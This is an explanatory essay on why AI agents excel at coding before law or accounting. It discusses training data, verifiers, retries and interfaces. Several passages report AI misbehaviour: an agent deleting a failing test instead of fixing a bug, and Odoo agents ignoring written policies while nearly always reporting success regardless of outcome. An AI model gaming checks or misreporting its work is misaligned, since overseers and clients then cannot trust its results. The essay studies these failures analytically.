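Few developers publish a full breakdown of their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, lists every source in *Olmo 3* (2025). Code from GitHub was about 1.5% of the text available for pretraining but 6.9% of the text the model trained on, because the developers repeated the code about three times and left out much of the ordinary web text. The midtraining data was more technical, with about 20% code and 19% mathematics. None of the midtraining sources was specific to law, accounting or any other profession, though general web pages and question sets presumably included some material on these professions.

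Ordinary web pages, by contrast, contain more text about business and law than about software. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to sort a large sample of web text by topic. Finance and business made up 7.5% of it, crime and law 3.1%, and software development only about 2%. The sample did not include code repositories, so these figures understate how much programming a model reads. Even so, if models know little about business or law, a lack of writing on those subjects is probably not the reason.

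The difference may lie in what the writing is about. A web page on company law usually explains the law or reports a case, and seldom shows a lawyer at work. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists legal procedures and diagnostic workflows among the kinds of knowledge that are sparse in training text. It notes that models can do well on bar exam questions but often make up answers about local statutes or lower courts' procedural rules. Such rules are often public, so some of the missing knowledge is written down but appears too rarely in the training text for a model to learn it reliably.

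### What a contract negotiation leaves in public

Suppose a software supplier and a hospital negotiate a contract. The supplier's first draft limits its liability to the fees paid in the past year. The hospital's lawyer strikes out the limit for data breaches and explains in a note to the client that a breach could cost far more than the fees. The supplier's lawyer asks the insurance department what the company's policy covers, then offers a limit of three times the annual fees. The hospital accepts in return for a longer notice period, which it cares about more.

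This resembles a pull request in that it has an original text, a series of marked changes, comments on them and a final version. But the drafts are in two law firms' files, the note to the client is confidential, and the call to the insurance department may have left no record.

The final contract may well be public. Companies listed in the United States must file their material contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them. A model that has read thousands of these can learn how lawyers word a limit on liability and which limits are common. It can't learn from them that three times the fees was a compromise, what the hospital gave up for it, or when a lawyer should have refused. Learning from these contracts is like learning to program from finished code without the history of changes.

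Some of the process does become public. Practice guides explain how to negotiate such clauses, lawsuits sometimes reveal drafts and emails, and US merger filings often describe the negotiations. Much commercial software is also private, but the public record of how software is made is still much larger. *daVinci-Dev* estimates that GitHub's public projects contain about 300 million pull requests.

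The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean model, also calls the scarcity of task data the central obstacle to training agents for office work. It explains that real office work is proprietary and that existing collections of agent data concentrate on web navigation, search and software engineering.

### Which documents teach a procedure

This matters only if models learn how to do things from documents that show the steps. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) provides some of the best early evidence that they do. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues wanted to know which pretraining documents made a model more likely to give a particular answer. Removing one document, retraining the model and comparing the results would measure this exactly, but repeating that for millions of documents would take far too much computation.

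They used an approximation called an influence function instead. For a document x, it is

I(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L(x) is the model's error in predicting the document, and ∇f and ∇L(x) are how these change with the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters would move if the document counted for slightly more. A positive result means giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. In a separate check, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

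They applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions in simple math, such as what the slope of a line between two points is.

The models seemed to draw on different kinds of documents for factual and reasoning questions. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve a similar problem with different numbers. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, which is consistent with the model learning the method.

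Code was over-represented among these documents. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that programmers use heavily, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance, and other code sources appeared about twice as often as expected. Code was also over-represented among the documents that made the right answers less likely, so more code isn't always better.

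If the same holds for professional work, a model would need enough examples of lawyers negotiating contracts, rather than text about every possible contract. The public record lacks those examples. But Ruis and colleagues tested only three kinds of school mathematics, used a small sample of the training data, and did not look at fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the models might instead depend on rare documents that the sample missed, though they consider this less likely.

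Later research has extended the idea but has not tested it on the professions. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning and found that examples from the same field helped most, though mathematics examples also helped with code and code examples helped with mathematics. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) took procedures from records of earlier reasoning and gave them to models working on new problems, which improved results in mathematics, science and coding.

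*How2Everything* (2026) comes closest to covering work outside programming. It extracted 351,000 how-to procedures from 980,000 web documents on 14 topics to test and train models. Written instructions are evidently plentiful in other fields, but they don't record how someone actually did the work. A bookkeeping tutorial explains how to post a prepaid expense, but it doesn't show an accountant finding the invoice, doubting the amount and calling the supplier.

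### Practice on coding tasks

Besides training coding agents on text, developers use reinforcement learning to train them on large numbers of software problems, where a project's own tests can often score the solutions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a rare count of the training tasks by type.

| Type of task | Number | Where the tasks came from |
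|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools, with questions written by models |
| Software engineering | 24,667 | Real projects and problems from GitHub |
| Running code in a notebook | 5,908 | Real tools and existing problems |
| General agent tasks | 4,417 | Artificial settings and artificial problems |

General tasks were about 5% of the total. DeepSeek had to invent them, while it could draw software tasks from millions of existing issues and pull requests. But search tasks outnumbered software tasks two to one, so coding did not dominate this model's practice by number of tasks. The count doesn't measure how much computing power went into each type.

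The programmer Armin Ronacher suggested in a talk that the use of coding agents also helps train them, according to the summary *Armin Ronacher*. In Ronacher's account, records of coding sessions go into reinforcement learning, the models get better at coding, and more people use them for it, which produces more sessions. This would help explain why agents became better at coding than at other work, since people use them heavily for programming. But Ronacher told the audience, "I actually have no idea," and was guessing as an outsider about what happens inside the laboratories.

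Two developers describe other sources of practice material. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek changed the data rather than the methods in the later stages of training this model, and built automated pipelines to generate tasks and their settings. NVIDIA's midtraining used mostly synthetic agent traces, which models produced while working on tasks chosen for the purpose. This kind of practice doesn't depend on users' sessions, though they may also contribute.

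### Developers who use their own agents

Haldar puts the most weight on the fact that the people who build the models also program with them, so they run into each failure themselves. Haldar argues that no other field has this much overlap between builders and users.

An engineer who sees an agent delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug knows at once that something is wrong, and may be able to change the training the same week. If an agent gives away too much in a contract, the engineer probably won't notice, and the lawyer who does notice works for a customer. This explanation is plausible, but for now it is based on testimony. Haldar's essay offers no data on it, and no published experiment seems to have separated the effect of developers being experts in the field from the effect of the training data.

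### Whether coding is easier or only came first

If developers worked on coding first and hardest, then coding's lead mainly reflects that effort and is little evidence that accounting or law is harder than coding for a model to learn.

Research on agents has favoured programming. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 agent benchmarks and matched a sample of their tasks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. A language model did the matching and agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, even though 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological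 convenience", meaning that researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check.

Benchmarks can determine what goes into a model's training data. *Olmo 3* chose its pretraining mixture by training many tiny models on different mixtures, testing each on a set of benchmarks that included plenty of mathematics and code, and picking the mixture with the best predicted average score. That mixture favoured web pages about science and software development. Emphasising other benchmarks produced different mixtures, so a laboratory that tested its models on contracts and audits might have chosen different text.

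Training on code also mostly improves coding. In *daVinci-Dev*, midtraining on pull requests and agent traces raised the larger model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by 12.5 points, but raised its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by only 1.6. We should expect this result whether coding leads because of training effort or because the data supplied expertise in programming, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

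A model's missing expertise in a field is hard to separate from a lack of training effort, because both may result from a shortage of public records. Laboratories put effort into coding partly because programmers had already published millions of problems with their solutions and tests, which made coding easier to train on. A laboratory that wanted to train equally hard on contract negotiation would first have needed to obtain the contracts' drafts.

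The best test would be to put similar effort into other fields and see whether the gap closes. Developers began something like this in 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes thousands of artificial workplaces, with documents and professional software, where a model practises office tasks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) used a standard list of occupations to generate tasks for a broad range of jobs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training models to search companies' SEC filings and support answers with evidence from them.

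Scores on office benchmarks rose steeply in the same year, which fits the view that the models had mainly lacked practice. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models that led those benchmarks in November came mostly from Anthropic and Google, whose training may differ from what these reports describe, and because the models' general ability was also improving.

This kind of practice also has limits. For *MiMo-V2.6*, an agent started from a survey of common professional work, then explored each artificial workplace and wrote tasks for it. The non-coding tasks for *IQuest-Q1* drew on public software tools and public skills, while its coding tasks came from real projects and industrial data. A model can become much more reliable at office work by practising what is already written down. But it can't learn why the hospital accepted three times the fees unless someone who was there puts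 the reason into the training data or the prompt.

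## Automatic checks in software and their absence elsewhere

When a coding agent misspells the name of a function, the program crashes and the harness adds the error message to the agent's prompt a moment later. When an agent charges an insurance payment to the wrong year, the mistake goes unnoticed until an accountant reads the books. This difference in feedback is the main alternative to missing expertise as an explanation for why agents became useful in software first. On that view, an agent would do much better at accounting, even without learning more about it, if something reliably caught its mistakes.

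### Checks during training and checks during a job

Verifiers can help an agent both during training and during a job. In reinforcement learning, training uses the verifier's scores to update the model, which can then apply what it learned to jobs that have no tests. During a job, the agent gets feedback from tests, from error messages and from compilers, which translate code into a form the machine can run and reject code that breaks the language's rules. This feedback goes into the prompt, so it helps only with that job.

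Some checks exist only during training. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* contrasts a coding task that comes with its own tests with a set of competition mathematics problems that can be checked against the official answers. A developer can use the answer key to train a model, but the model won't have a key for new problems.

To catch up, a field such as accounting would need verifiers only in AI developers' laboratories if checks during training matter most. If checks during the job matter most, each client's office would need its own verifiers.

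Feedback during a job also varies in how much information it contains. An agent that gets a bare rejection learns only that it should try something else. A failing test usually shows which function went wrong, along with the expected and actual results. If a check on the $12,000 insurance payment reported that the expense should be $3,000, the agent could probably work out the rule about prepaid expenses, so the check would have supplied some expertise as well as a verdict.

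### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei gives the best-known argument that checking determines what AI learns. He starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

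According to Wei's law, the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei divides verifiability into five parts. The table shows how they apply to fixing a bug and to the contract negotiation from the previous section.

| Property | Fixing a bug in a well-tested project | Negotiating the hospital's liability clause |
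|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Mostly, once the tests exist | Two good lawyers may disagree |
| A check takes seconds | Usually seconds or minutes | The clause may matter only years later, after a breach |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes, on many computers | Each draft needs a lawyer's time |
| The check closely tracks quality | Fairly closely, though tests miss some bugs and most matters of style | Loosely, since a bad clause does no harm if no breach occurs |
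| The check can rank solutions | Partly, by the number of tests passed | Partly, if an experienced lawyer compares drafts |

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Wei acknowledges this, noting that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The success of coding agents doesn't settle whether the law is true either, since laboratories also gave coding priority. In another version of the essay, on the page of *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei calls the law a rule and adds that it doesn't predict how long AI will take to solve a given problem. This makes the law hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that a lagging field needs more time.

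Several writers have argued that a reliable check is not enough to train a model on a task. Andrej Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that the model must also be able to restart the task and attempt it many times efficiently. When a task doesn't meet these conditions, developers must hope that skills generalise from other tasks, or use weaker methods such as imitation.

In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 interview with a maker of mathematics videos, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that agents have improved slowly at operating a computer, even though it is easy to check whether they have completed a task such as booking an event. If a developer had a model practise the same purchase on Amazon a thousand times in parallel, Amazon would block it, and building copies of websites takes a lot of labour. By contrast, a developer can copy a software project in a fixed state hundreds of times and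 have the model attempt the same feature in each copy. Because every attempt starts from the same point, any difference in the results must come from what the model did. Patel calls this quality grindability, and describes his theory as naive because he works outside the AI laboratories.

Alperen Keles, whose earlier writing on the subject Wei recommends, offers a counterexample to the simple version of the law. You can check a list of prime factors by multiplying them together and comparing the result with the original number. Yet nobody expects a model to become good at factoring very large numbers by practising, because the check doesn't show how close a wrong answer is. Keles concludes that the limit is "verifiable progress" rather than verifiability. Wei partly anticipated this objection with the fifth property. Wei also suggests averaging many pass-or-fail results to create a graded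 score, but that doesn't help if every attempt fails.

*three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes successive models' attempts to reproduce an experiment with 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, although the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The same check was available in 2023, but the models weren't yet good enough to learn from it. Their attempts were so poor that even scoring them against all 14 requirements would have shown little difference between them.

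If this holds generally, a verifier is useful in training only once a model knows enough to succeed sometimes. In programming, pretraining on public code supplied that knowledge. The coding agents' lead may therefore depend on public code and tests together, and it might not make sense to ask how much each contributed separately.

### How far retries can take an agent

During a job, a verifier lets an agent discard a bad attempt and make another. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of getting a task right on each independent attempt, and a perfect verifier accepts all right answers and rejects all wrong ones. The agent then fails only if every attempt is wrong. With eight attempts the probability of that is 0.7 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 6%, so the agent succeeds 94% of the time. For n attempts that each succeed with probability p, the formula is

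P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Now suppose the verifier also accepts half of the wrong answers. An attempt can be right and accepted (30%), wrong and accepted (35%), or wrong and rejected (35%). After a rejection, the agent is back where it started. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and S the probability that the first accepted answer is right. Then

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)S

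because the agent either succeeds at once or has a wrong answer rejected and faces the same odds again. Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)f) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) ≈ 46%

More attempts cannot raise this figure, because they make the verifier more likely to accept an answer without making an accepted answer more likely to be right. With a limit of n attempts, the probability of getting a correct, accepted answer is S multiplied by the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which is 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s = p + (1 − p)f. The table uses these formulas for an agent that is right 30% of the time.

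| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Success with up to 8 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 100% |
| 5% | 86% | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% | 46% |
| All | 30% | 30% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general formula that also covers verifiers that reject some right answers. These rejections do little harm if the agent can keep trying, but they can do considerable harm if it can't. In one of Iyengar's tests on SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent that made a single attempt solved 32.5% of the problems. When a language model screened the attempts, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct fixes and the agent couldn't try again.

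The formulas assume that the attempts are independent and that all tasks are equally hard, which is rarely true. In Iyengar's example, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Under those assumptions, it would solve 96% of the problems at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

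An agent that lacks expertise is often in the same position. If it doesn't know a company's rule for small payments, it may choose the standard treatment on all eight attempts, and a verifier that returns only pass or fail will reject all eight. Retrying would work if there were only two or three plausible treatments. Otherwise the agent needs to learn the rule from a person or an error message.

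### How reliable real checks are

Software tests are good but imperfect verifiers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish them from proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs. They ran a much larger set of tests on solutions that had passed the original tests for two sets of short programming problems. Some solutions failed, and those from weaker models failed more often. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by a strong one.

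They also penalized wrong answers, since a bug that passes the tests may end up in a product. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was often fewer than ten. For a weak model, it could be zero if a wrong answer did more harm than a right one did good.

Iyengar found an apparently opposite pattern on one of the same sets of problems. The original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. The two results measure different things. A larger share of a strong model's mistakes pass the tests because they are more plausible, but it makes far fewer mistakes. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then by the formula above, 88% of the weak model's accepted answers would be right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. Still, a fixed set of tests catches a smaller share of mistakes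 as models improve, so programmers have to keep adding to it.

Tests also miss much of what programmers care about. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong solutions that passed the tests also followed naming conventions and other style rules less closely than correct ones. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored far lower on FrontierCode, which grades scope and conventions, than on SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierCode tasks may be harder, but coding agents also seem less reliable on work that the usual tests don't check.

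Outside software, the available check is often another language model, and those checks have been less reliable. Iyengar tested eight models as judges of answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of them. Adding more judges helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared models trained to score answers with the simpler method of having a model answer several times and taking the most common answer. On legal questions with only a few possible answers, the scoring models added little or made the results worse. They helped much more on the most complex set of questions. The study used small models that are now well behind the best.

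In any field, some tasks are easier for a model to check than others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking answers helped models more on Sudoku and certain logic puzzles than on tasks like multiplying matrices, which have no similar shortcut for checking. Much professional work probably lacks such a shortcut too. An accountant checking whether a colleague found every invoice that runs past the year end, for example, has to go through most of the payments again.

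Robotics has a similar problem. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of how researchers decide whether a robot has done its task, concludes that the easier a type of verifier is to obtain, the less researchers can trust its verdicts. People give the most direct judgement of whether the robot did what they wanted, but asking them is expensive.

### Coding agents in a business system

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, from April 2026, shows what can happen when an agent gets good feedback about its code and almost none about the business. Maksim Ivanov, Abhijay Rana and Gokul Prabhakaran of Agentic Labs set up a fictional firm in Odoo 19, software that businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing, manufacturing and staff. They gave the firm products, suppliers, prices and delivery times.

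The agent had a command line, access to the database and brief examples of five kinds of Odoo record, but no full documentation. It had to explore the system and change it by writing code. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both set to reason for as long as possible.

There were 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. In one, a customer needs 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent must decide who gets the existing stock and what to manufacture. Written policies require it to keep a gross margin of at least 25% and minimise purchasing costs, and forbid it to raise the list price. When the agent finished, a verifier it could not see compared the database with the correct result and scored it in four ways:

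- whether it met all the constraints in the request and the company's data;
- whether it found the best solution, such as the cheapest way to fill an order;
- whether it linked the records properly, so that a purchase order pointed to the sale it was for;
- whether it followed the written policies.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on the first ten scenarios, which were easy jobs like creating an order, choosing the cheapest supplier or issuing an invoice. The researchers then made the scenarios harder, until the agent had to make five or more decisions under five or more constraints. At medium difficulty, its solutions worked but cost more than necessary. On the hardest scenarios, it stopped meeting the constraints and linked fewer of the records properly. GPT-5's plans were often as good or better, but it scored lower because it made more mistakes in the code that carried them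 out.

The clearest failure involved a policy to order only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country, but the agent's code instead counted a vendor as American if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. A Canadian firm called Northern Timber would pass this filter, while an Ohio firm called Lakeside Metals might not. No error appears, because the code is valid and produces a list of vendors. A purchase order to a vendor in the wrong country is also a valid record in Odoo.

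In another scenario, the agent had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed without evidence that they were in a fridge, searched for a location with that name, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown them out. The boards were in the warehouse with the rest of the stock. In other runs, the agent ignored rules. One policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled them separately. In some purchasing tasks, it looked up margin requirements and delivery times correctly, then made plans that violated them.

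The agent nearly always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. The researchers attribute this to uneven feedback. If the agent misspelled a field or sent badly formed data, Odoo returned an error, and the agent fixed it. If it chose an expensive supplier or broke a policy, Odoo returned no error. They suggest that training had the same imbalance, so models learned to treat code that runs as a finished job. That assumption is often reasonable in software, because tests also check the code.

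This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The researchers never gave the agent the verifier's results during a job to see whether it would correct itself, and they had no access to details of the models' training. Some of the hardest scenarios were also hard for people to solve without a computer, so part of the decline could reflect weak planning. Both models date from 2025, and the best agents of late 2026 might do much better.

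Even so, missing expertise does not explain these failures well. The agent had the rule about American vendors, the rule about consecutive days and the margin requirement in its prompt or in data it had read. It may have lacked some expertise in Odoo, since an experienced user would have known to look for the country field. But a more detailed procedure for ordering only from American vendors might not have helped, since the agent ignored other rules it had read. A one-line test that every vendor on a new purchase order had a US country code would have caught the vendor mistake immediately.

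### Mathematics as a test case

AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics, as we would expect if automatic checks are what matters. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the field, as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof came out of months of work with Claude and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

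The proof was certified within a day, though nobody could have read it that quickly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Accountants have no comparable check for a set of books.

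A check this reliable also makes an unreliable agent useful. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, roughly 9%. That is an extraordinary achievement in mathematics, where failures matter little if people can identify the successes. An agent that got 9% of tax returns right would be useless unless someone could identify the correct ones with little effort.

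But machine-checked proofs explain less of this progress than one might expect. Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three others and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Patel points out that when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometric conjecture earlier in the year, the published version of its reasoning contained no Lean. Sanderson adds that Google DeepMind's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad worked in Lean one year and in ordinary language the next. Both think a checkable final result may matter more in training than a check on every step. Sanderson still thinks machine-checked proofs would help readers a great deal, because even a 1% error rate would leave mathematicians unsure which of many AI papers deserved their time.

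The bigger difficulty is that mathematics also has an enormous public record. Journals and textbooks contain proofs with the steps written out. According to Torres's summary, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The expertise explanation therefore predicts success in mathematics just as the feedback explanation does, and models given written guidance did better there too. The results are also strong evidence that models can reason very well, at least in this field. So mathematics supports the feedback explanation without favouring it over the others.

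Some mathematical work is hard to check, so comparing different kinds of mathematical work might separate the explanations better. Patel's example is group theory, the study of symmetry, which began with Évariste Galois's work on equations in the early 19th century. The academy rejected Galois's papers, and the value of his idea took about a hundred years to become clear. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about groups is true, but not that groups are worth studying. If feedback matters most, models should remain much better at proving theorems than at inventing concepts. In June, Patel and Sanderson still considered inventing concepts an open challenge, though they were describing an impression rather than a measurement.

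### The expertise inside a verifier

Feedback depends partly on expertise, because someone who writes a verifier needs to know what good work looks like. Wei mentions that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing materials beforehand, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests. A project's tests record what its programmers know about how the software should behave, including unusual cases that caused problems in the past.

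Keles argues that correctness is ultimately subjective, since two people would never write exactly the same tests for the same system. Even a perfect proof checker doesn't ensure that anyone has stated the right theorem, which is a practical problem in mathematics too. According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's Lean proofs matched the original problems. The Riemann proof avoided this because experts in number theory and Lean had already written and vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis.

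The checker also needs experts. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that a burst of errors turned up in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, of which there are now 36, and by building some with their own proofs of correctness.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much human judgement goes into a verifier that decides whether an agent has completed a task on the web, such as booking a table. Of two existing verifiers, one wrongly accepted at least 22% of failed attempts and the other at least 45%, which is close to the half used in the calculation above. A human expert built a better one over three weeks and 32 experiments. It wrongly accepted between 1% and 8% of failed attempts,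 and agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

Much of the work was deciding what a reasonable user would accept. The researchers assumed that most users would not mind if an agent rounded $5.95 to $6 or booked the right restaurant through a different website, but would mind if it added a warranty they hadn't asked for. When a language model wrote the criteria, it often added requirements that were not in the task. An AI agent designing the verifier from scratch took about a day and reached roughly 70% of the expert's quality. It made small, cautious changes and missed the expert's most important ideas. But when the agent started from the expert's best version, it improved that version.

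*Veritas* (November 2026) similarly suggests that knowing a field's rules isn't enough to know which of them to enforce. It describes a harness that writes verifiers automatically, using a library of rules about each domain and a set of principles for writing good checks. Its verifiers agreed with the official ones more often than those of seven ordinary harnesses using the same model. But on a customer-service benchmark, when the agent had the domain rules and extra evidence without the principles, its verifiers were worse than an ordinary harness's, because it used the extra information to add checks that rejected correct work.

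These results make it hard to say that coding agents lead because of feedback rather than expertise. At the company with the $5,000 expense rule, whoever writes an automatic check for the rule must know both the rule and the exception for one subsidiary, and could just as well put both in the agent's instructions.

A check still differs from an instruction in two ways. An agent can read an instruction and ignore it, as the Odoo agents did, whereas a failing check keeps returning to the prompt until the agent deals with it. A check can also draw on tacit knowledge. The accountant who senses that an insurance figure is too low can reject the work without being able to write a procedure for spotting the error. With enough of these judgments, a developer could train a model to recognise bad figures, though collecting them would take a lot of accountants' time.

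Software's main advantage may be that many projects can use the same checks. A compiler enforces the same rules for everyone who uses a language, so a few experts' work benefits millions of projects. Accounting software also has some shared checks, and usually rejects an entry whose debits and credits don't balance. But a check for one company's $5,000 rule is useful only to that company, and nobody can write it correctly without first finding out about the company's subsidiary.

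## Acting through text and code, and where that fails

A software project is mostly a folder of text files, and programmers work on it by editing those files and typing commands. This suits a language model, which works in text. An agent can search every file for a name, see exactly which lines an edit changed, run the same command again, and restore an earlier version if the edit was a mistake. Much other work involves graphical programs, images, meetings and phone calls, or systems the agent has no permission to enter. If this difference explains why agents do worse in other fields, an agent could reason well, know accounting thoroughly and still do an accountant's job badly.

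### Correcting an invoice in two ways

Suppose a supplier sends invoice 4471 for $1,680, and a clerk records it as $1,860. Nobody has paid it yet, and an agent has to correct the record. If the accounting program accepts typed commands, the agent may need only four.

1. The agent searches for invoice 4471. The program returns a line of text with the supplier, the amount and the status.
2. The agent extracts the text of the supplier's PDF and finds the total, 1,680.00.
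3. The agent sets the recorded amount to 1680.00.
4. The agent reads the record again and compares the two figures.

The amounts reach the model as text, so it doesn't have to recognise digits in a picture. A mistyped command returns an error message. An accountant can read the four commands afterwards to see what changed. The agent could also put the same steps in a script to correct 300 invoices.

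Errors are still possible. Two suppliers may both have an invoice 4471. The command may change the total without recalculating the sales tax, which the program's own form would do automatically. If the PDF is a scan, it contains an image of the invoice and no text, so the agent has to read the image.

In a graphical interface, the harness sends the model a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a point on the screen, and then gets a new screenshot. To correct the invoice, it has to find the search box, type the number, pick the right row from a list that may also contain invoice 4417, open the record, read the PDF in another window, return to the record, select the old amount, type the new one and save. It may misread a digit. If it doesn't select the old amount before typing, the field will contain the digits of both amounts. If the screenshot is taken before a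 warning appears, the agent may wrongly treat the change as saved. Many of these mistakes, like the Odoo agent's mistakes about vendors, produce no error message.

Taking more actions to do a job also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each action succeeds with probability r and the agent never repairs a mistake, a job of n actions succeeds with probability rⁿ. When r is 99%, the chance of success is 96% for four commands, 89% for 12 actions on a screen and 5% for 300 actions. Agents do repair some mistakes, so the real decline is less steep.

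### Code as a general means of action

In 2024, agents typically acted by naming one tool and its inputs in a fixed format. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed CodeAct, in which the model writes a short Python program instead. For most of the models tested, CodeAct worked as well as the older formats or better. It raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points and required up to 30% fewer actions.

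Acting through code helps agents partly because a program can repeat a step, store a result and pass it to the next step. An agent that checks 300 invoices one tool call at a time may need 300 calls, while a program needs one loop. The model can also use software packages that other people have written. Models had also read a great deal of code in pretraining, so part of the advantage comes from training.

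Those models are now far out of date, but developers still use the idea. Claude Cowork and Codex do office work partly by writing and running code. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham suspected APEX-Agents was understating what models could do, because its harness offered 79 tools, many of which only wrapped well-known Python packages for editing Word and PowerPoint files. They thought a coding-only harness such as Claude Code would work better, since the models probably already knew those packages.

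A test from December 2026 supports them, though the difference it found was small. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Agents either worked from screenshots and could only click and type, or worked on the files with code. A program without a language model then checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% using the screen, and the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code. The difference in cost was larger, with an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 costing $2.90 through the screen and $0.94 with code.

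Agents do not always do better with text commands than with a graphical interface. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same goals, starting files and verifiers for both interfaces. The best agent using the screen, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1%. The best agent using commands, the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%, and GPT-5.4 passed only 24.3% with commands.

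The main problem was that the commands didn't cover everything the programs could do. The commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the verifiers checked. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, success rose to 69.3%. They treat that figure as an upper limit because they used the verifiers to find what was missing. They also barred the agents from writing their own code to edit files, which a coding agent would normally do.

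Some agents using commands also failed because they lacked knowledge that is built into graphical programs. A graphical program fills in default names, offers only certain options and leads the user through the steps in order. An agent using commands has to know these conventions, and it often guessed them wrong. Similarly, the form that recalculates sales tax on the invoice contains a little of an accountant's knowledge, which an agent loses by bypassing the form.

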